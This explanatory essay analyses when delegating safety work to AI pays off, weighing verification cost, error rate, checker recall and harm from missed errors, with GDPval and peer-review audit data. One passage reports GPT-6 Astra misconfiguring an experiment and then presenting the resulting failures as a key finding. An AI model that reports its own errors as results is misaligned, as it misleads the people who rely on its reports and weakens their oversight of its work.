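# Missed errors, harm and reversibility in cost-ratio rules for delegating safety work to AI

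## The cost-ratio rule and what it assumes

The cost-ratio rule is a rule of thumb: delegate a task to an AI system when checking the result costs much less than doing the work. Versions of it appear in advice to programmers and managers and in economic theory, usually with the same reasoning. AI output has become cheap while the time of people who can judge it has stayed expensive, so it makes sense to spend that time where it yields the most finished work.

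To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a researcher at an AI safety organisation needs a table of the incident-reporting duties that twenty governments place on AI developers. Making the table by hand takes ten hours. With AI, the researcher spends a quarter of an hour writing instructions, gets a draft within minutes, and then spends two hours checking the entries against the laws they cite. Checking takes a fifth as long as making the table by hand, so a researcher who follows the cost-ratio rule delegates.

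The production cost, P, is the hours or money a person needs to do the task without AI, which is ten hours for the table. The generation cost, G, is what it takes to instruct and run the AI, and is usually small compared with P. The verification cost, V, is what it takes to check one AI output. Checking the table takes two hours, so the verification-to-production ratio, V/P, is 0.2. This ratio leaves out two quantities needed to describe quality. The error rate, e, is the probability that an unchecked output contains an error that matters, such as a wrong reporting deadline but not a misspelt ministry. Checker recall, r, is the share of erroneous outputs that the checker catches. If the AI made a hundred such tables, thirty of them with a serious error, and the researcher caught twenty-four of the thirty, e would be 0.3 and r would be 0.8.

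### How people state the rule

Programmers met the problem early because coding agents made code easy to write but left it hard to review. Clifford (2026), in *Agentics*, sorts tasks by two costs. The cost to implement is the time and expertise needed to produce the code, and the cost to verify is the time and expertise needed to confirm that it is correct. Clifford delegates freely when the cost to implement is high and the cost to verify is low. When the reverse is true, he advises taking part in every step, so that the developer builds a detailed mental model of the code. When both costs are low, the choice hardly matters. Delegation becomes a trap when both are high. An agent has some chance of producing in an hour what would take a developer days or weeks, so people keep trying. They then face a check as demanding as the work they skipped, without the understanding they would have gained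 by doing it.

The grid preserves size, which a ratio discards. Ten minutes of checking on a ten-minute task and two weeks of checking on a two-week task both give a V/P of 1, but only the second can make a project fail. Clifford also argues that V can rise over time. When a team ships code without enough checking, the whole codebase becomes harder to reason about, so the next feature takes more work to check. He calls this verification debt. P depends on how the person would do the task without delegating it. Clifford rarely writes code by hand any more, so he compares delegation with working alongside the agent and guiding each structural decision. For someone in that position, a P based on unaided work overstates what delegation saves.

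Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, accounts for how often the AI fails, which Clifford's axes leave out. His version, in One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, has three variables: human baseline time, which is P; the probability that a given attempt meets the user's bar; and AI process time, which is the time to request, wait for and evaluate an output, or roughly G + V. The user spends the process time on every attempt and hopes to avoid spending the baseline time. If a task takes a person an hour and checking the output takes thirty minutes, delegation is worthwhile only when success is very likely, but for a ten-hour task, several hours of working with the AI may be worthwhile.

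A blog post, *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), writes the same trade as a formula. With w for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the post's other terms translated into the symbols above, the fraction is

(G + V) / (wP)

and anything above 1 means that the person would have finished sooner alone. The post's example is generous to the AI: a 45-minute task, five minutes to write the prompt, one minute to run it and five to check the answer. V/P is 0.11, about as good as anyone could ask for. If every second attempt succeeds, the fraction is 0.49. At one success in four it is 0.98, and at one in five it is 1.22, a loss.

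Rearranged, the condition is that (G + V)/P must be smaller than the success rate, w. When G is negligible, V/P must be less than w, which replaces the vague phrase "much less" with a specific threshold. The researcher with the ten-hour table needs the AI to succeed on more than 22.5% of attempts. Guessing w is risky. *The Futzing Fraction* argues that users underestimate the time they spend checking and overestimate how often the AI gets things right, because they remember a prompt that saved four hours but forget a wasted ten minutes.

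*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the comparison from a single task to the whole economy. It models two cost curves. The cost to automate falls steeply as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is harder to reduce, because it depends on human attention and on feedback latency, the delay before outcomes show whether a piece of work was right. A programmer can run a short piece of code at once, but someone who commissions a forecast for 2030, or a policy meant to prevent a rare accident, may wait years for the outcome, and until then has to pay for expert judgement or go without a check. Catalini and colleagues use the same idea to explain why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds.

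The two costs divide work into four zones:

- the safe industrial zone, cheap to automate and affordable to verify
- the runaway risk zone, cheap to automate and unaffordable to verify
- the human artisan zone, hard to automate but verifiable
- the pure tacit zone, where neither is feasible

They worry most about the runaway risk zone, where, they argue, a firm gains by using unchecked output and the rest of society carries the hidden risk. They also expect the supply of competent checkers to shrink, because AI is taking over the routine jobs that teach people to judge work.

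V seems less fixed than a press summary, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), suggests when it describes human checking time as fixed by biology. Clifford spent about two extra hours having an agent build automated tests for one of his tools, including nightly runs with random inputs, and got more thorough checking than he could previously have justified. V falls along with G when a machine can do part of the check. Catalini and colleagues have a stronger case when the check consists of waiting or of an expert's judgement.

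### GDPval's formula and figures

The best-known measurements of these quantities come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, so a typical task is to produce a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's deliverable with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

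To estimate savings, Patwardhan and colleagues took P from the hours that experts reported for each task, multiplied by the median wage in the occupation. The average was 404 minutes, or $361. They took V from the time graders spent the first time they assessed a task: 109 minutes, or $86. The win rate, w, is how often graders rated the AI's deliverable better than the expert's. The authors then imagined an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result and does the whole job by hand if it falls short. The expected cost is

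G + V + (1 − w)P

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% and cost about $0.76 a task to run. Adding $86 for review and 0.61 × $361 for the expert to redo the remaining tasks brings the average to about $307 a task, which is 1.18 times cheaper than using the expert alone. The naive comparison leaves out review and rework. It divides the expert's cost (P) by the model's (G) and puts the model at 474 times cheaper.

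The table shows how many times cheaper each model made the work in the cost analysis by Patwardhan and colleagues. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

| Model | Win rate | Naive comparison | One try, then do it by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
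| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o looks best in the naive comparison but loses money in the other two, because its win rate of 12.5% is below the average V/P of 0.24. Repeated tries increase the loss. GPT-5's gains are modest, and they are smaller in time than in money, with one try making the expert 1.12 times faster.

These figures are from 2025, and win rates have risen considerably since. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied with the expert 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' *GDPval* (2026), a conference poster by the benchmark's makers, puts the top model at roughly 74% on the same measure. Mollick cites 72% for GPT-5.2, also counting ties, and calculates that a seven-hour task with an hour of checking would save three hours on average. His inputs actually give about three hours spent and four saved, before any time for prompting.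 With GDPval's measured times of 404 minutes for the task and 109 for checking, the saving is about three hours.

Few comparable rates are available for the models of late 2026. OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks current models on a variant of GDPval, but it uses Elo ratings, which measure models relative to one another and so cannot be used as w.

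If w is 0.74 and GPT-5's costs stay the same, the expected cost drops to about $181, half the expert's. Even a model that never failed would come to about a quarter of the expert's cost, because review would still cost $86. As w approaches 1, the saving approaches a factor of P/V. The best argument for tracking V/P is that review makes up more of the remaining cost as models get stronger.

Tests on one organisation's own work suggest more caution about w. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable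 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. A basic chart-making task had already been dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

Delegation is a pure loss under GDPval's formula when w is near zero. This is probably too pessimistic, because the formula adds a full P for every rejected output, while a person who repairs a draft that is two-thirds right may well finish sooner than one who starts again.

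### Why the rule appeals to people planning AI safety work

Someone planning AI safety work has limited expert hours and a growing supply of cheap AI labour. Catalini and colleagues describe the same problem in the wider economy. Under the cost-ratio rule, tasks with the lowest V/P are delegated first, because they yield the most work per hour of expert attention. At GDPval's averages, an hour of review covers 3.7 hours of professional work if the output passes.

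The inputs are also easy to get. A team that has written ten policy briefs can roughly estimate how long the eleventh would take to write and to review, whereas estimating e and r requires an experiment or at least a record of past errors. The case for delegating also gets stronger as models improve, which suits people who expect AI research to speed up and want safety research to keep pace.

The rule is sound for some safety work. When a computer checks a formal proof, the program accepts or rejects every step, so V is small and r is close to 1 for the statement proved. The rule is less reliable when planners apply it to a threat model for a company's network, a policy brief or a forecast. Such a document may be quick to read, making V/P low, but the chance of spotting its errors is unknown.

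### The assumption that reviewers catch every bad output

GDPval's formula allows two outcomes. Either the reviewer accepts an output, with probability w, and the job is done, or the reviewer rejects it and the expert does the job by hand. The formula has no separate term for a wrong output that the reviewer accepts. Such an output counts towards w, and therefore as a saving, so the calculation is correct only if r = 1.

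An example with an invented error rate shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that P is $361 and V is $86, as in GDPval, that G is $1, and that 30% of outputs contain an error that matters. A reviewer who catches every error and never rejects sound work sends back 30% of tasks, at an expected cost of $195 a task. A second reviewer who spends the same time but catches only half the errors sends back 15%, at an expected cost of $141. The worse reviewer appears cheaper, although 15 of every 100 outputs go into use with an error that matters. Approving everything unread would reduce the cost to G alone, the figure used in the naive comparison.

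The graders who determined GDPval's win rate could compare each AI deliverable with a human expert's version, which a delegator would not have. Even so, two graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A lost comparison is also not necessarily an error. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of the ratings the expert preferred the AI's version. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covers things like a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Applied to the 61% of comparisons that GPT-5 did not win, these shares suggest an e of about 0.18 if only bad and catastrophic outputs count as errors, and a catastrophic output about once in 55 tasks.

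Some errors are hard to see because the AI reports them as results. In one of the Epoch tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text each could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reviewer who read the write-up but not the run settings could easily have passed it. Errors in the researcher's table of reporting duties can be hard to see too. Two hours spent checking each entry against its statute will catch wrong entries but not a law that the AI left out.

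*The Futzing Fraction* says that its simple sum cannot capture the error that "slips through and starts doing damage". Patwardhan and colleagues likewise write that their analysis "does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes", and warn that in certain fields such mistakes cost far more than their number would suggest. They also leave out the time people spend reviewing human work and the chance that the human deliverable is bad. Both omissions make the AI look worse, so correcting the formula could move the answer in either direction. GPT-5 saved only $54 on the average task, and a rule that counts missed errors has to weigh that saving against the probability of a missed error, e(1 − r), multiplied by the harm it does.

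## A delegation rule that counts missed errors

Someone with a task and an AI system has at least three options: do the work by hand, delegate it and use the output unchecked, or delegate it and check the output before using it. Each option has an expected cost, which is its average cost over many similar tasks. The rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

Three of the quantities in these costs do not appear in the cost-ratio rule. Harm, L, is the expected loss from acting on a missed error. It has the same units as P and V and already allows for the chance that someone later finds the error and undoes its effects. The human error rate, h, is the probability that a person doing the same work makes an error that matters. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound outputs that the checker wrongly rejects.

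### The expected cost of each option

Doing the work by hand costs the person's time plus the expected harm from the person's own errors:

P + hL

Delegating without a check takes very little time, but every AI error goes into use:

G + eL

Delegating with a check costs

G + V + [er + (1 − e)f](P + hL) + e(1 − r)L

The person spends G and V on every task. The expression in square brackets is the probability that the checker rejects the output. In it, er is the chance that the output is wrong and the checker notices, and (1 − e)f is the chance that the output is sound and the checker rejects it anyway. After a rejection, the person does the task by hand, which takes P and carries the usual risk of human error, hence P + hL. The last term is the probability of a missed error multiplied by the harm.

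For the researcher who needs a table of reporting duties, suppose P is ten hours, G a quarter of an hour, V two hours, e 0.3 and r 0.8. These figures are again invented. Suppose the researcher also rejects one sound table in ten. Out of a hundred AI-made tables, the researcher rejects 24 of the thirty bad ones and seven of the seventy good ones. That leaves 31 tables to redo by hand and lets six bad ones into use. If the researcher's own work is always right, the total for checked delegation is 5.35 hours per table plus 6% of L. When a missed error does 50 hours of harm, the total is 8.35 hours, compared with 10 for making the table by hand and 15.25 for using the AI's table unchecked. When a missed error does 200 hours of harm, the total for checked delegation rises to 17.35 hours, so making the table by hand is better.

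Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse almost the same model, but without false alarms. They show that splitting tasks between options never beats using the best single option, because expected cost is linear in the share of tasks delegated. A small change in e or r can therefore change the best choice for a whole class of tasks. They also let the person repair a faulty draft for a fraction of P instead of starting again, which lowers the expected cost of checked delegation but leaves the pattern of choices much the same.

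The formulas use a single L for human and AI errors, although an AI might make stranger errors that do more damage. They also treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 hours as equal to a certain loss of ten hours. That assumption is acceptable for an organisation that handles many small tasks, but poor when a loss would end the organisation.

### What the ratio leaves out

If h and f are zero, dividing the cost of checked delegation by P gives

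G/P + V/P + er + e(1 − r)L/P

On this scale, doing the work by hand costs 1. The cost-ratio rule uses V/P and neglects G/P, usually with good reason. It also omits er + e(1 − r)L/P. The first term, er, is the cost of redoing the work when the checker catches an error. For the researcher's table it is 0.24, which is more than the V/P of 0.2. The second term is the harm from missed errors relative to the cost of the work, and it has no upper limit.

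Better recall raises the first part and lowers the second. GDPval's formula contains only the first, so it favours a careless reviewer. If the sum includes harm and L is greater than P, a reviewer who catches every error leads to a lower total cost than one who spends the same time and catches half.

Setting the cost of checked delegation equal to P and solving for L gives the break-even harm:

L* = [P(1 − er) − G − V] / [e(1 − r)]

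The numerator is the time that delegation saves if missed errors do no harm. The denominator is the probability of a missed error. If the numerator is negative, checking and rework take longer than doing the original task, so delegation wastes time even when missed errors are harmless.

With no false alarms, L* for the researcher's table is 5.35/0.06, or about 89 hours. If a wrong deadline would lose the organisation more than that, the researcher should make the table by hand.

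L* depends much more on recall, r, than on checking time, V. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 raises L* from 89 hours to 168. Halving V raises it only to 106, and a check that took no time but had the same recall would raise it to about 123. A team that focuses on making review faster may therefore be improving the less important number.

V/P ranks tasks correctly when e, r, G/P and L/P are the same for all of them. The task with the lowest V/P then also has the lowest cost relative to P. These conditions roughly hold for a batch of similar jobs, such as two hundred summaries that one model writes, one team reviews and the same readers use. Even then, V/P alone isn't enough to decide whether the first task is worth delegating.

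The conditions are unlikely to hold across all of an organisation's work. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks that take an expert up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Win rates also varied by occupation and file type. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out context such as where to find the data. Reducing G by writing a hasty prompt may therefore raise e.

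A constant L/P is even less plausible. Changing a firewall rule takes minutes, but a mistake can expose a whole network, while an error in a three-week literature review may only require a correction.

People who delegate a lot seem to take harm into account without a formula. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude, the company's AI model, and interviewed 53 of them. One described Claude as excellent wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which closely matches the cost-ratio rule. But staff also tended to delegate work where quality mattered little, such as throwaway research code, and said they supervised more closely when the stakes were high.

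### Three cases in which the ratio misleads

The following cases use invented figures, in hours, with G and f at zero. The cheapest option in each row is in bold.

| Case | V/P | By hand | Delegated unchecked | Delegated and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Access rules, no human error | 0.1 | **10** | 100 | 31.7 |
| 2. Sorting abstracts | 1.2 | 10 | **1** | at least 12.5 |
| 3. Access rules, 5% human error | 0.1 | 60 | 100 | **35.2** |

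In case 1, an AI company needs rules for who may copy its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Writing them takes a security engineer ten hours, and checking an AI draft takes one. A tenth of drafts contain a serious gap, the engineer catches 70% of those, and each missed gap leads to 1,000 hours of investigation and recovery. On average, checked delegation takes one hour of checking and 0.7 hours of rework, and causes 30 hours of harm. That total is about three times the ten hours needed to do the work by hand, even though a V/P of 0.1 seems to favor delegation strongly. L*, the harm per missed gap at which the two options break even, is about 277 hours, far below the 1,000 hours in this case. To break even at 1,000 hours, the engineer would have to catch about 92% of the gaps in the same hour of checking.

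In Case 2, the cost-ratio rule is wrong in the other direction. A research team wants several hundred abstracts sorted by topic for an internal reading list. Sorting them by hand takes ten hours, while checking the AI's labels takes twelve, because the checker has to read every abstract and compare the labels. Under the rule, the team keeps the task. But only 5% of the AI's lists contain an error that matters, and such an error leads to twenty hours of misdirected reading, so using the list unchecked wastes one hour on average. Sorting by hand would take less time only if an error wasted more than 200 hours.

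Cases 1 and 2 assume that people make no errors. Case 3 repeats case 1 but gives the engineer a 5% chance of leaving a serious gap in rules written by hand. Writing the rules by hand now totals 60 hours, made up of ten hours of work and 50 hours of expected harm. The total for checked delegation rises only to 35.2 hours, because human error affects just the 7% of tasks that the engineer rejects and redoes. High stakes therefore favour delegation in this case, unlike in case 1.

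The comparison depends on how often an accepted output contains an error. With no false alarms, that probability is

e(1 − r)/(1 − er)

or 3.2% in this example. If h is higher than that, checked delegation produces fewer errors than a person does, and greater harm only strengthens the case for it. If h is lower, there is still a break-even harm, though a larger one than when h is zero. At a harm of 1,000 hours, the engineer's choice turns on whether h is above or below 2.3%. Few organisations know their own error rates that precisely.

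However, Case 3 compares reviewed AI work with unreviewed human work. Suppose a colleague spends an hour checking the engineer's rules, also with 70% recall, and the engineer rewrites whatever the colleague rejects. The cost of the engineer's work then falls from 60 hours to 28.1, less than the 35.2 for checked delegation. When the stakes are this high, the options should include reviewing the human's work.

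Huang and colleagues give an example with real data in which people make many errors. They used a dataset of chest X-ray readings to estimate the terms of their model for one clinician and 38 patient cases. A reading counted as a success only if it matched a panel of experts on all fourteen conditions. The clinician succeeded in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded in 14. From these results and the reading times, Huang and colleagues inferred a detection rate of 0.093, which corresponds to r, and a checking time that works out at 62% of the time for an unaided reading.

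Under the expected-cost rule, checked delegation is never the best choice with these figures, because the check finds too few errors to justify its cost. If an error costs less than about thirteen times P, using the AI's readings unchecked has the lowest expected cost. Above that, the clinician should read the X-rays alone. However, the estimate of r is very weak because it depends on one case, the difference between 14 successes and 15. Huang and colleagues offer the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, not as a test of it.

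### Adding catastrophic errors to GDPval

In GDPval, one attempt with GPT-5 followed by expert review saved $54 on a task that cost $361 by hand. We can use the severity ratings to ask how much harm would cancel that saving.

Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures catastrophic, so about 1.8% of all tasks ended in a catastrophic output. A reviewer with 90% recall would miss one on 0.18% of tasks. The $54 saving would then disappear if missed catastrophic errors cost an average of about $30,000 each ($54 / 0.0018). With 60% recall, the reviewer would miss four times as many, and the figure would drop to about $7,400. Both recall values are illustrations, because GDPval did not measure recall. The calculation also includes the cost of redoing every failure, even the few the reviewer misses, but correcting this changes the result by only a few per cent.

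For many of the benchmark's 44 occupations, $7,400 is not a large loss. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more. Bad outputs also do harm, and together with catastrophic ones they came to about 18% of all tasks. If reviewers miss a tenth of these outputs, an average harm of about $3,100 is enough to cancel the saving. If they miss four-tenths, the figure falls to about $760.

Stronger models change the calculation considerably. At the rate of roughly 74% wins and ties that Patwardhan and colleagues reported in 2026, the saving is about $180 a task. If 3% of failures are still catastrophic, an assumption made for illustration, the break-even harm is about $230,000 at 90% recall and $58,000 at 60%. The 3% may not hold, because a model that makes fewer errors might have eliminated the trivial ones first, leaving a larger share of serious ones among its failures. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first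 in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* with a score of 1,866, but a relative score doesn't measure how bad a model's worst outputs are.

Nobody measured how often the experts make catastrophic errors, which is a serious gap in the calculation. Graders rated the severity of GPT-5's losing deliverables but not of the experts' work, so the calculation treats the experts as if they never made such an error. Under GDPval's formula, the expert does 61% of tasks by hand after a failed attempt, so delegation removes the risk of human error from the other 39%. With 90% recall, delegation leads to fewer catastrophic errors overall if experts make one in more than about 0.5% of tasks (one in 210). With 60% recall, the threshold is about 1.9% (one in 53). Rates of that size seem quite possible for professionals working without review. The $30,000 and $7,400 break-even points therefore apply only to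 an expert who never makes a catastrophic error, and the true ones are higher.

### When checking pays

Once someone has decided to delegate, it remains to decide whether to check. With h and f at zero, subtracting the cost of checked delegation from the cost of unchecked delegation leaves er(L − P) − V, so checking pays when

er(L − P) > V

Here er is the chance that the check catches an error. Each catch avoids the harm, L, but requires the person to redo the work at a cost of P. If L is less than P, checking is never worthwhile, because the error does less harm than redoing the work would cost. Huang and colleagues derive the same condition, which they call "verification surplus", with an allowance for human error in the redone work. Both human error and false alarms make checking less worthwhile.

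The researcher should use the AI's table unchecked if L, the loss from a missed error, is below about 18 hours. If L is between 18 hours and the L* of 89 hours, the researcher should check the table, and if L is above 89 hours, the researcher should make the table by hand.

In case 1, an hour of checking prevents a net 69 hours of expected loss, but delegating was still a mistake. A team that looks only at how much its reviews catch could easily overlook that mistake. In case 2, even a perfect check would be worth only half an hour, and checking takes twelve hours.

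Manufacturers face a similar choice when they decide whether to inspect parts from a supplier. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule for this, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with two of his examples. If k₁ is the cost of inspecting one part and k₂ is the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective one, the factory should inspect every part when the share of defective parts exceeds k₁/k₂, and otherwise inspect none.

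In the first example, a television maker spends $0.30 to test each circuit, and repairing a set with a bad circuit costs $30, so the threshold is 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits are defective, but the company tests them all. This wastes about $0.30 per circuit and adds $17.76 to the cost of each sixty-circuit television. In the second example, a department store spends $0.25 to check the paperwork for a transaction, and correcting a mistake later costs $500. The threshold is 0.05% and the error rate is 0.1%, so the store should check everything.

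Deming's rule is a special case of er(L − P) > V. His inspection cost, k₁, corresponds to V, and his repair cost, k₂, corresponds to L − P. The price of the replacement part cancels out of L − P because the factory has to replace a bad part whether it finds the defect early or late. If inspection is perfect, the condition becomes e > V/(L − P), which has the same form as Deming's. If the checker misses some errors, the threshold rises to V/[r(L − P)]. A worse checker should therefore check less often, because each check prevents less loss on average.

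SPC for Excel lists the assumptions behind the rule, and two of them rarely hold for a policy brief or a threat model. They are that the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, and that a defective part always makes the product fail that test. Under these assumptions, no defect reaches a customer, and the damage is limited to the cost of a repair. Written advice usually has no final test, so people may not notice an error until a ministry has acted on the advice.

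Even in manufacturing, k₂, the cost of accepting a defective part, is hard to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" apart from this difficulty. In Baudin's view, most of the cost is damage to the company's reputation, and it grows the further a defect travels before someone finds it.

Using AI output unchecked also requires an estimate of e, and a clean record gives less assurance than it appears to. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record. If every error rate seemed equally likely at the outset, and the first n items were sound, the probability that the next one is sound is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A team that has carefully audited twenty AI outputs and found no errors should therefore put e at about 4.5%, not zero. With the researcher's values for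 P, V and r, checking would still be worthwhile if a missed error would do more than 65 hours' worth of harm.

The supplier's quality also has to be stable. According to SPC for Excel, a factory following the "no inspection" policy must still inspect enough parts to know that the supplier's process has not changed. With AI, a new model version or a new kind of task can change e suddenly. Occasional audits can reveal such a change, but they offer little protection against rare errors. In Baudin's example, a supplier has delivered three defective parts in a million, and a new lot of a thousand has a 99.6% chance of being free of defects. Inspecting 510 of them and finding nothing wrong raises that chance only to 99.8%.

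### Work that would otherwise go undone

A small team with a long list of projects may have nobody with ten hours to spare. Delegating a project to AI should then be compared with leaving it undone, rather than with ten hours of a person's work. In Anthropic's survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. This included interactive dashboards, documentation and exploratory projects that would not have been worth doing by hand.

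The rule can accommodate this with a fourth option. Let B be the value of a sound result, in the same units as P. Leaving the task undone costs B. A wrong result also forfeits B, so L has to include that lost value as well as any damage. If the person would drop the task after a rejection rather than do it by hand, B takes the place of P + hL in the cost of checked delegation. With no false alarms, the break-even harm becomes

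[B(1 − er) − G − V] / [e(1 − r)]

This is the formula for L* with B in place of P.

The effect depends on why the work would go undone, which is often because it isn't worth much. If the table of reporting duties is worth only four hours to the researcher, who would never spend ten hours on it, the break-even harm falls from 89 hours to 13. If the harm is greater than 13 hours, the researcher should do without the table. Someone who measures the benefit of delegation by P will therefore accept too much risk on low-value work.

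Researchers who study productivity have run into the same problem. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked, because the two can differ when AI changes which tasks people choose. In a separate analysis, METR describes an extreme version it calls "Cadillac tasks", which people would never have done without AI because they took too long, but now do in large numbers. Multiplying the number of such tasks by the hours each would have taken by hand can greatly overstate the gain. Epoch AI treats its estimates of time saved by software engineers as an upper bound because, without AI, the engineers would have built less or built something different.

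The objection is much stronger when the work is valuable but nobody is free to do it. Suppose the table is worth 50 hours because it would shape an important submission to a regulator, but all the staff are busy with more urgent work. Replacing P with 50 raises the break-even harm to about 600 hours, nearly seven times the original figure. A safety organisation in this position can reasonably delegate work that it would keep under the comparison with P.

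That figure is too generous because it assumes the checker's hours are easy to find. If staff are so busy that each hour is worth six times its usual value, making the table by hand takes the equivalent of 60 hours, which explains why nobody does it. Writing the instructions and checking the result then take the equivalent of 13.5 hours instead of 2.25, and the break-even harm falls to about 410 hours. The shortage also makes it more tempting to skip the check. With these figures, checking is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than 100 hours' worth of harm.

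## How often checkers miss errors

The researcher with the table of reporting duties can time the two-hour check but cannot tell how many wrong deadlines it missed. Measuring recall requires knowing where the errors are, so experimenters usually plant them. They take documents that seem sound, alter each in a few places and record the changes. A checker who has not seen the record then reviews the altered copies. Recall is the number of planted errors the checker reports, divided by the number planted.

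This method counts single errors, while r counts whole outputs. The two rates are equal if each faulty output contains one error. If it contains more, finding any of them is enough to reject the output, so r is higher. A checker who finds each error 60% of the time will find at least one of two errors 84% of the time. That helps only if the person then redoes the work. Someone who fixes only what the checker found will remove both errors 36% of the time.

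Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, spread errors evenly across the categories of a taxonomy, and warns that the kinds AI misses could be the most common ones in real papers. Recall figures also mean little without a count of false alarms, because a checker that complained about every sentence would catch every error. Experimenters often skip that count because it takes so much work. The original documents contain real errors too, so an expert has to judge every complaint.

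### AI checkers

Litvak planted errors in ten open-access psychology papers and had general-purpose models and two commercial review tools look for them. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made harder errors, partly by deleting text. Of the final 100, the best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

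All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' disclosures about preregistration and their statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged that these were missing, though without them a reader cannot tell whether the authors tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A law missing from the researcher's table is the same kind of error.

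GPT-5.5 made its 71 catches in 512 comments, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. Someone has to read them all, which adds to V. If each comment took two minutes (an invented figure), sorting them would take about an hour and forty minutes per paper.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) counted false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in thirty recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types: citations that misrepresent the cited work, wrong numbers, wrong mathematics, and general faults such as contradictions between sections. Each altered copy contained four errors, and the reviewers also saw a clean copy of every paper. A panel of three AI models decided which errors each review had identified. For one paper, an author made the same decisions without seeing the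 panel's, and credited the reviewers with catching 31.1% of the errors, compared with the panel's 34.8%.

Instructions made a very large difference to how many errors the AI caught. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the same model and tools but two prompts. One was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the other was a manual of nearly 6,000 words on what to look for and how. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that the agent caught with each prompt.

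| Error type | Astrophysics, one sentence | Astrophysics, manual | Machine learning, one sentence | Machine learning, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 8.9 | 26.7 | 15.6 | 60.0 |
| Numbers | 42.2 | 91.1 | 42.2 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics | 19.0 | 71.4 | 24.4 | 71.1 |
| General | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 75.6 |
| All types | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |

On the astrophysics papers, the agent with the manual wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to test the papers' claims. With the one-sentence prompt, it had the same tools but just read each paper and replied. A 471-word prompt that only named the four types of error achieved most of the gain, with recall of 53% on astrophysics and 67% on machine learning. However, with this shorter prompt, 16.7% of the agent's complaints about clean copies of the astrophysics papers were wrong, compared with 3.5% with the full manual.

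The choice of model mattered about as much. Given the one-sentence prompt and no tools, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9%. A team therefore can't estimate r well if it knows only that an AI checked the work.

Citation errors were the hardest to catch. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited astrophysics papers but never did. Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has to open them, and it caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, apparently because the models' training data already covered much of the literature. The astrophysics result is probably the better guide for a policy brief on a law passed last month, which wouldn't be in any model's training data.

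An average over all errors can also overstate how well a checker catches the errors that matter. Among the general faults planted in machine-learning papers, the systems caught 71% of the "subtle" ones but only 45% of the "clear" ones. The subtle faults were typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. Because the error rate, e, includes only errors that matter, r should be measured on those errors too.

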